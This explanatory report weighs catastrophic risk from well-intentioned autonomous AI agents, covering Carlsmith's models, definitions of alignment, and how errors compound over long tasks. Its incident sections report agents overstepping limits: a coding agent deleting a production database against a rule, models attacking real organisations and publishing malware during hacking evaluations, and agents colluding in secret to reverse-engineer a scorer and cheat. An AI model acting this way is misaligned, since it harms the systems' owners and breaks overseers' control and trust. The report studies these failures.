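# Catastrophic risk from highly autonomous AI systems that have no misaligned goals

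## The question: what risk is left when an AI system's goals are good

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, today usually with a large language model at its core. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, checks the result and picks its next action. For example, a system that logs in and moves a company's customer records to a new database is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to move them is not. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

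Much of the research on how highly autonomous AI systems could cause a catastrophe concerns systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. This leaves open how much danger remains when a system tries to do what its principals want and they let it act freely.

### Latitude, goals and catastrophe

Latitude is what an agent may do, and is able to do, without a person approving each step. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) names both parts. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in the agent's surroundings through which it can affect the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. An agent that drafts a hospital's drug orders for a pharmacist to sign has little latitude, but it has much more if it can place the orders itself with nobody watching.

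A misaligned goal is one that a system pursues but that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one in certain storms. He contrasts this with a system that is supposed to make money on the stock market and buys a share that then falls. If the system was trying to make money, its objective was not flawed and the loss was a mistake, meaning harm that a system causes without knowing that its action would cause it. Carlsmith doubts that the line between misaligned goals and mistakes is always deep or easy to draw. The borderline cases matter a good deal, but these two examples are clear enough to start from.

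There are two levels of catastrophe. The lesser is harm on a national or global scale that nobody can quickly undo, such as the Chernobyl accident, which cost about $770 billion by the figure Carlsmith cites, or the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost about $16 trillion in the United States alone. The greater is existential catastrophe, which is permanent and affects all of civilisation. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines it as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. Human extinction would qualify, and he thinks a world in which AI systems had permanently taken all power from humans very probably would too. Even a sound argument that some kind of AI failure could never end civilisation may not rule out harm on the scale of Chernobyl.

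### The motive-times-opportunity model

One common way of reasoning about catastrophe from AI agents treats it like a crime, which takes somebody who means to do it and a chance to carry it out. As a formula:

*R* = *M* × *O*

Here *R* is the risk of catastrophe and *M* is the probability that the agent has misaligned goals. *O* is the probability that an agent with such goals would bring about a catastrophe, given the latitude its deployers allow it. If *M* is 10% and *O* is 20%, the risk is 2%. If either factor is zero, so is the risk. A malevolent system that cannot affect anything is harmless. On this formula, a well-intentioned system is also harmless, however much latitude it has.

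The formula also implies that the risk added by extra latitude depends on *M*. Each percentage point that a deployer adds to *O* raises the risk by *M* times one point. If *M* is 10%, extra latitude adds a tenth of the risk it would add with an agent that was certain to be misaligned, and if *M* is zero, it adds none. A deployer who trusts the agent's goals and reasons in this way has no safety reason to keep a person in the loop for anything.

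"Motive times opportunity" is a summary label for a style of argument, not a quotation, though some published wording comes close. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluator METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR sorted its evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

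Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, start from psychological and criminological theories in which harmful conduct requires motivation, capability and weak control together. They score AI systems on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiply the three scores, so a system that scores zero for motive scores zero overall, however capable it is. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in frontier systems, does not multiply scores, but it also treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives similar conditions and adds that deployers must put the system where it has, or can gain, "access and opportunity to cause harm".

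METR's "opportunity" mostly concerns safeguards, and several authors treat capability as a separate factor, whereas the two-factor formula includes it in *O*. But in all these versions, removing the motive removes the risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most carefully worked example is a 2021 report that Carlsmith wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and execute plans, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy. Carlsmith broke the path to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

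| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
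| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last figure is his "~5%" chance of existential catastrophe. By the same numbers, the chance of trillion-dollar damage from misaligned power-seeking (fourth row) is about 13.5%, more than twice as high.

Misalignment enters at premise 3. If developers learn to build systems whose goals are reliably good, that premise's probability can be set to zero. The product becomes 65% × 80% × 0 × 65% × 40% × 95%, which is zero whatever the other five numbers are. However, premise 3 compares two difficulties, and its being false would not guarantee that every deployed system had good goals. In premise 4, a system actually seeks power because of a problem with its objectives, so it may be better to set that premise to zero instead,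 which also makes the product zero.

Carlsmith also gives a shorter version that is even closer in structure to the two-factor formula. It multiplies the probabilities that the systems become feasible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look fit to deploy (35%), and that the misaligned ones disempower humanity (20%). The result is 4.6%, close to that of the longer version.

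He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises.

### What Carlsmith has revised

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. That doubles the estimate, or more, and leaves the zero where it was.

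Carlsmith later changed how his argument treats motive. In 2021 he relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, so an agent with faulty objectives will by default tend to seek it. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an essay he wrote between then and 2025, already treats the agent's attitude towards the actions it would have to take to gain power as a separate factor. In 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he writes that he had left instrumental convergence too amorphous. An agent may have some reason to seek power but much better reasons to do its job.

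The 2025 essay sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in problematic and unintended ways. The first concerns agency. The AI must make plans, act on them, stick to them, and at some point consider a plan that involves going rogue. The second concerns motivation. The AI must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking its way to more computers, but it may not have time. The third concerns incentives. Given its motivations and options, the AI must see going rogue as better than its best alternative.

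Carlsmith illustrates the third group with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She sees a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. He draws her choice as a diagram. As an inequality it comes to roughly this:

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

The chance of success is *p*. *A* is how much she values the money in those circumstances (Carlsmith's "ambition"), and *I* is how much she minds lying and stealing to get it ("inhibition"). *F* is how much she fears a failed attempt, and *S* is how satisfied she is with carrying on as before. She steals if the left side is larger.

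Written out like this, the framework shows that motive and opportunity are not independent factors, which the simple product hides. If an AI is so powerful that almost any takeover attempt would succeed, *p* is close to 1 and fear of failure no longer deters it. With so many routes available, the AI can probably find one it does not mind, so *I* shrinks too. The only remaining condition is *A* > *S*, which a slight preference for power is enough to satisfy. A flaw in an agent's goals that makes no difference under narrow latitude can therefore become decisive under wide latitude, and a deployer who estimated *M* before widening the latitude would have estimated the wrong quantity.

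Carlsmith concludes that safety can come from combining two kinds of control. Motivation control shapes what the AI wants, while option control, which includes limits on latitude, shapes what it can do and what it stands to gain or lose. He compares this to how societies limit crime. They teach children that it is wrong and make it hard to get away with, and they don't expect citizens to be trustworthy with unlimited power.

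Even with the added structure, *A* is still zero if the AI sees no value in unauthorised power, so the left side of the inequality cannot rise above zero. An AI that places any positive value on doing its job will then do it, whatever its options.

### What the zero covers

None of these sources claims that good goals make AI safe. Carlsmith writes about misaligned power-seeking, and his estimate explicitly excludes scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". He also notes that a system that is fully aligned, in his sense, can still cause a catastrophe by making a mistake or being deceived. METR set out to assess only misalignment risk. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens, and its list of conditions applies to the active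 kind.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report defines the risk in its misalignment chapter as harm "induced by misaligned computations", according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account on the forum LessWrong. By that definition, the risk is zero if there are no misaligned computations. But the report treats automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons as separate threats.

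So the mistake lies in a step that a reader or a deployer might add, which is to conclude from the product's zero that AI no longer poses any catastrophic risk. The product describes only one route to catastrophe, and its zero means that this route is closed. A full account would add the other routes as further terms, so one must also show that they carry little or no risk. A system can cause a catastrophe without having any goals, as the reactor at Chernobyl did.

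Carlsmith gives a serious reason to think that the other routes matter less. An AI that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as the power it already has allows. The harm may be hard to undo, as nuclear contamination is, but the AI will not try to spread it or resist people who try to stop it. He therefore expects that people would usually notice and correct such a failure long before it could threaten civilisation as a whole.

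This argument seems right as a presumption for existential catastrophe and for agents with narrow latitude, but it is weaker elsewhere. "The power it already has" means the agent's latitude, which deployers have made wide in the case considered here. An agent's willingness to stop helps only if somebody notices in time that it should. And because the argument concerns existential scale, it has little bearing on harm on the scale of Chernobyl, where the damage occurred even though no agent was resisting.

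There is also reason to expect that people will check AI systems' work less. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes current practice, in which AI systems are limited in the actions they can take and humans check their outputs, particularly where a mistake would be costly. Redwood expects powerful systems to run fully autonomously at massive scale later on, because that will be very productive, "in the absence of misalignment risks at least". But human checks also catch mistakes that don't come from misalignment, so removing them would let more of those mistakes through even if every system's goals were good.

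The name for what remains with *M* at zero is residual risk, and it has several candidate sources:

- Over a long task an agent can build on an early error, and every further step is another chance of a fatal one.
- Many agents that share the same underlying model or training data can fail in the same way at once, and the failure of one can bring down others that depend on it.
- A person can do harm through an agent that has no harmful aim of its own.
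- As people approve fewer of an agent's steps, they can lose the ability to notice, understand, stop and correct what it does.
- AI systems that carry out safety research can get it wrong without any wish to sabotage it, and people may then trust later systems that they should not.

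## What counts as an AI without misaligned goals

Setting *M* to zero requires deciding what it means for a system to have good goals, and there are at least three possible standards. Under an intent standard, the system tries to do what its principal wants. Under a values standard, it has good values of its own, which it might act on even if the principal objected. Under an outcome standard, its actions turn out well. A system can easily meet one standard and fail another, and the choice of standard affects how much risk remains to be examined.

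### Trying to help, having good values, and doing well

The best-known version of the intent standard comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment". His example of a misaligned system was one that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, when humanity wants to flourish.

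Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying her hardest to do what her employer wants. She can still misunderstand an instruction. She may know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effect, or she may foresee it but not know that her employer would mind. If her job is to build AI systems, she may build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe only her motives.

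In another of Christiano's examples, an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. He counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to do what the operator wanted, and buying apples was its best guess at what that was. An aligned AI could also be wrong about whether to ask first, which it would decide by weighing how much the choice matters to the operator, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be.

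The values standard gives different answers. A charity's bookkeeping agent might conclude that the charity's money would save more lives elsewhere and transfer it there without permission. The agent may have excellent values, but it isn't doing what the charity wants. An agent that writes whatever letters a fraudster asks for is doing what its principal wants, though its values are poor or absent. Setting *M* to zero on the values standard would therefore also remove many cases in which a person does harm through an obedient agent, and those cases belong in the residual risk.

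Under the outcome standard, a system that causes a catastrophe has not acted well, so it never had good goals. Residual risk is therefore zero by definition, which doesn't help a deployer decide whether to give an agent more latitude. Nobody could apply the standard in advance either, because the outcome is what the deployer is trying to predict.

Some published definitions fall between intent and outcome. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets the aim of creating agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and requires them to achieve those intentions robustly, so an agent that tries and fails does not qualify. This is a sensible target for engineers, since users want results, not just effort. But it mixes an agent's competence with its motives, and the motive-times-opportunity model depends on separating them.

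The intent standard suits this report because it specifies the system's motive but leaves open what the system knows, how capable it is and what its principal wants. Christiano says a broader definition would also be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because a broader one would include many other problems, which he thinks are much less urgent and probably need very different techniques. A reader can accept the narrow definition and still doubt that those problems are less urgent.

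He also calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It is not clear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, and one cannot simply infer the system's motives from its training objective. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. "What H wants" is even harder to define. A system might infer its operator's wishes from her behaviour using a badly wrong theory of how people choose, and so pursue something she has no interest in. It is unclear whether such a system is still trying to do what she wants.

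One way to tell whether a system has misaligned goals is to correct its mistaken belief about what the user wants and see what it does. If it drops a project on learning that she doesn't want it, it had misunderstood her wishes, but if it carries on, it was not trying to do what she wants. A system that is hiding its aims could pretend, so passing the test doesn't prove good intent, though failing it is informative. "Belief" here means only how a system's reasoning and behaviour respond to evidence.

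### Did the system know?

A division that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025 relies on a similar idea. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.
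- Mistakes: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

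Only misalignment belongs in *M*. The other kinds of harm can happen even when every system is well-intentioned, although Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They grouped risks that call for similar countermeasures, so a bad actor who works with a misaligned AI would fall under two areas. They stress that the areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

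Two details of the definitions matter for borderline cases. First, Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in what they call a very expansive sense. It covers a learned "instinctive" bias, and also a system that has learned in training to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good, so a system can be sincere and still count as misaligned. Second, their definition of a mistake involves a *short* sequence of outputs. Harm that builds up gradually over a long autonomous task does not fit that wording well, but it is still a mistake in the plainer sense of Carlsmith's stock-market example.

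The line between mistakes and misalignment is clear in some cases but not in others. Suppose an administrator tells an agent to delete a company's old user accounts. She means accounts that nobody has used for a year, but the agent deletes all those opened more than a year ago. If the agent didn't know what she meant, this is a mistake by either definition. But if it regularly chose whichever reading let it finish soonest, that would look like a learned bias, which Shah and colleagues count as misalignment.

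Suppose instead that the agent understands the administrator correctly but relies on an out-of-date usage log, when it could have found a newer one in a few seconds. It did not know that people were still using the accounts, but it should have checked. Whether this failure reflects a misaligned goal depends on why it did not check. If it did not occur to the agent that the log might be old, it made an error of judgement. If it had reason to suspect a problem and avoided finding out because the answer might have delayed the task, it was putting completion ahead of what the administrator wanted.

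Finally, the agent may delete the accounts despite a written rule against deleting anything without confirmation. It may have considered the rule and overridden it, or it may have failed to apply it, because a rule in the text an agent is working from may have no effect on its next step. So although this seems like the clearest case of misalignment, the broken rule doesn't establish that the agent knew it was about to cause harm, even though it shows the action was unwanted.

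### PocketOS: a broken rule and a written confession

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and the backups stored with it at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

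Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reported that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data and the recent backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reported that the credential it used gave it more power than PocketOS had realised. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company eventually recovered its data. Crane blamed more than one bad command, describing the episode as evidence of "systemic failures", according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

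Crane then asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote what he calls a confession, which listed the safety rules it had violated and drew much of the attention. The confession doesn't prove that the agent knew what it was doing, because an agent that can see a record of its actions and a list of rules can compare the two without any access to why it acted. Being asked to explain itself after a disaster may also have encouraged the agent to answer with a confession. The Verge advised taking the details "with a grain of salt" because some of them came from the chatbot.

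An experiment on a different model supports that caution. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic cut off the record of a run by Claude Mythos 5 at various points and asked the model whether its actions might be doing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. The record was the same in both conditions, so at least some of the difference came from how they asked.

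Without the confession, we know that the agent broke the rules by deleting the volume, but not whether it knew what the volume contained. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says that the agent misinterpreted the task and deleted the data by mistake. That is the most likely reading, since fixing a credential problem in a test copy gives an agent no reason to want the live data gone. The entry is not strong support for it, though, because the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated. Rerunning the task and telling the agent that the volume holds live customer data would give much better evidence. If the agent stopped, the original deletion was a mistake, but if it went ahead, the problem was its goals, or at least its priorities.

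### Anthropic's evaluations: a false belief, with help

Anthropic has run this kind of test on its own incidents, and the results changed its diagnosis. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that three Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The company found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In each incident, it had asked a model to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target as a hacking exercise, and had told the model that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the exercises had noticed.

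The three models took their surroundings to be different things, judging by the reasoning they wrote out as they worked:

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did as evidence of a real target came in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company, which it assumed to be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, even after noticing signs of the real internet | Continued until the session timed out |
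| An internal research model | A simulated copy of the whole internet | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the company had given its models a false belief and had seen no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the same incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In the full assessment, published in September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It called both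 misalignment. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it has not yet studied as closely.

The case against Mythos 5 is the most detailed. The model had published malicious software to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, it had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

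They also restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the target was real, the share of reruns in which the model remarked on this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns either way. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

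This case resembles the agent that avoids looking at the newer log. Mythos 5 stopped when it was certain that the target was real, which suggests some aversion to harming real systems, but it did not stop when this was only very likely. A person who cared about the harm would not need certainty to stop, so I would not count this run as a simple mistake, even though Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. I would treat the figures with some caution because AI graders produced most of them and the reruns began partway through the task.

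Opus 4.7 is a more mixed case. It correctly identified the company as real but wrongly believed that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its behaviour therefore depended on a correctable belief about its principal's wishes, which counts in its favour, but it had almost never tried to check that belief before acting. The internal research model did test its surroundings. It drew the wrong conclusion but stopped when it saw its error. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model kept going in most reruns.

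Another experiment bears on rules that an agent has but does not apply. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, although the reminder was still available to it. A model can evidently become less likely to follow a rule after a few steps of its own activity. Something like this may have happened at PocketOS, though nobody has shown that it did.

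### Hugging Face: the agents knew

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As in Anthropic's incident, AI agents in a hacking evaluation reached a real company's systems, but the agents in the two incidents differed in what they thought they were doing.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed that an automated scorer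 would read their records to check how they had reached the answer. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

The agents' instructions had ruled out other ways of solving the tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. This is misalignment by Shah and colleagues' test, because the agents knew that the developer did not intend what they were doing and did it anyway. OpenAI had not intended their goal and would have rejected it, even though it was narrow and had nothing to do with power for its own sake.

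The OpenAI agents did falsely believe that OpenAI was using a scorer that read their records. They could in fact have obtained full marks with answers they had already worked out by a forbidden shortcut. If someone had told them this, they might well have left Hugging Face alone, but only because cheating had become easier. The truth would have helped them do what OpenAI did not want, whereas telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked permission made it more likely to do what Anthropic wanted.

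Their reasoning is also imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long records, and caught those agents making errors. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many followed requests from other agents, but not why they continued after recognising that the activity was out of scope.

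### Is every serious failure misalignment under another name?

Anthropic's change of mind invites a general objection. It first described the models as well-meaning but acting on a false belief, then on closer study attributed much of their behavior to misalignment. Perhaps every serious failure would turn out to involve misalignment, because carelessness shows what an agent cares about. An agent that cared enough about its principal's data would check before deleting anything, and one that cared enough about strangers would make sure that its targets were fictional. If so, a well-intentioned system would hardly ever do serious harm, and reducing *M* to zero would bring the risk close to zero after all.

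Much of this objection is right, but it cannot cover every case. Christiano's definition already covers how an agent decides whether to ask its principal a question, so an agent that never bothers to ask about something important may not be trying very hard to do what the principal wants. But checking takes time, and principals do not want an agent to check everything, so even a careful agent has to guess which checks matter and will sometimes guess wrong. The grid agent may have looked at every maintenance record it had and found nothing about the faulty line. Calling that misalignment as well would mean requiring the agent to be right, which is the outcome standard again.

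The usual reply to the objection is that different causes call for different remedies, which is how Shah and colleagues justify their division. They suggest addressing mistakes by making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that verify its actions are safe, and deploying it in stages. For misalignment, they suggest better oversight during training and security measures that treat the AI as an untrusted insider. The two problems differ most in the effect of greater capability, which helps an agent that is trying to do the right thing but can also help an agent with misaligned goals pursue them more effectively.

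The reply works for clear cases, but there is considerable overlap. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and this holds whatever the models' motives. A credential with narrower powers would have protected PocketOS in the same way. The remedy for recklessness, however, supports the objection. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* quotes Anthropic's assessment, which concluded that "current training approaches are likely able to address" the failures it had seen. If fixing a careless model means changing what it gives weight to, it makes sense to say that its goals were part of the problem.

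It seems best, then, to include recklessness in *M*, which makes *M* at zero a more demanding condition. Besides searching a model for hidden goals and finding none, a developer would also need to show that the model takes evidence of harm seriously when that evidence gets in the way of finishing a task. Mythos 5 did not do this reliably. A model that does this reliably can still act on a false belief it had no good reason to question, misread a request that seemed clear, or check many things but miss the one that mattered.

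## How errors compound over long autonomous tasks

Each extra step in a long task gives a well-intentioned agent another chance to act on a false belief or miss a necessary check, so the chance of at least one error grows even if the steps are independent. An early error can also spoil the steps that build on it. For example, an agent moving a hospital's records might misread the date format in the first file and then record 40,000 wrong dates of birth without making another mistake.

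### The chance of finishing without an error

Suppose an agent makes a fatal error with probability *q* at each step, whatever happened before. It gets through one step with probability 1 − *q*, through two with probability (1 − *q*)², and through *n* steps with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the agent's chance of failing at each step, *q*, is 1%, it has a 90% chance of finishing 10 steps, a 37% chance of finishing 100 and almost no chance of finishing 1,000. Its chance of success falls to *s* after ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *q*) steps, so it reaches 50% after about 69 steps.

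Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When accuracy per step is already high, a gain that barely shows on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of finishing from 69 steps to 693.

So far every error has been fatal, whereas a real agent can often notice an error and undo it. If it catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors, only *q*(1 − *r*) per step survive, and the chance of finishing becomes

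(1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent that notices 95% of its errors and can repair 95% of those has an *r* of about 90%. That cuts the surviving error rate to about a tenth, so the agent can take about ten times as many steps before an error survives. But checking can also add errors, because the agent may "fix" a step that was already right. If it spoils a share *a* of its correct steps this way, the error rate per step is *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*.

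| Agent with a 1% error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Repairs 90% of its errors | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Repairs 90%, but spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 94% | 55% | 0.3% |

Two kinds of error also limit how high *r* can go. The agent will miss an error if the false belief that caused it also guides the check. If 5% of errors are like this, no amount of self-checking can increase the length of task the agent can complete by more than about twentyfold. Other errors are easy to notice but impossible to undo. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the agent could not have reversed it even if it had noticed the mistake immediately afterwards. Repair therefore helps more in a test copy that the agent can restore than on live systems, where wide latitude matters.

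### Ord's half-life model

The steps of a real task are hard to define, so the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measured a task's length by the time a skilled human would need. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next human-minute of work.

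His model follows from the formula for *n* steps. Cut a task of *t* minutes into *n* equal pieces, and let the agent fail in each with probability λ*t*/*n*, where λ is the hazard rate. Its chance of success is (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ*t*) as the pieces get smaller. Writing *T*₅₀ for the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, this becomes

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

*T*₅₀ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The chance of success is 50% for a task one half-life long, 25% for two half-lives and 12.5% for three. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks will complete only a quarter of its two-day tasks.

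In this model, the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate *p* is *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 3 hours 13 minutes, 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes, and 99.9% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

Ord thought the good fit to the data hinted at how agents fail. One would expect such a fit if tasks were chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and if agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claimed only that the hazard was roughly constant, and only for one set of tasks.

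### Testing the model on METR's figures

Those tasks came from METR, the evaluator whose report on rogue deployments was discussed earlier. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its success rate on the curve is 50%. Human time is a measure of the task's difficulty, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for ten hours.

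METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant hazard predicts about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the gap was small enough that Ord put it within the margin of error, but later models moved further from the prediction. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a minute more than METR's initial estimate. The newsletter post Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range at the time, so 16 hours is better read as a minimum. Taking 27 minutes and 3 hours 6 minutes as the two models' 80% horizons, the comparison looks like this:

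| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Opus 4.5 reaches 80% reliability only on tasks less than a third as long as the half-life model predicts. A deployer who knew only Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and used the half-life model to choose a safe task length would have chosen one far too long.

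Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve. METR cautioned in a January 2026 note that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot bend separately at the top and the bottom. If a new model starts to solve some very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% point can move to shorter tasks even though the model has not got worse at any task.

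### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Ord himself abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

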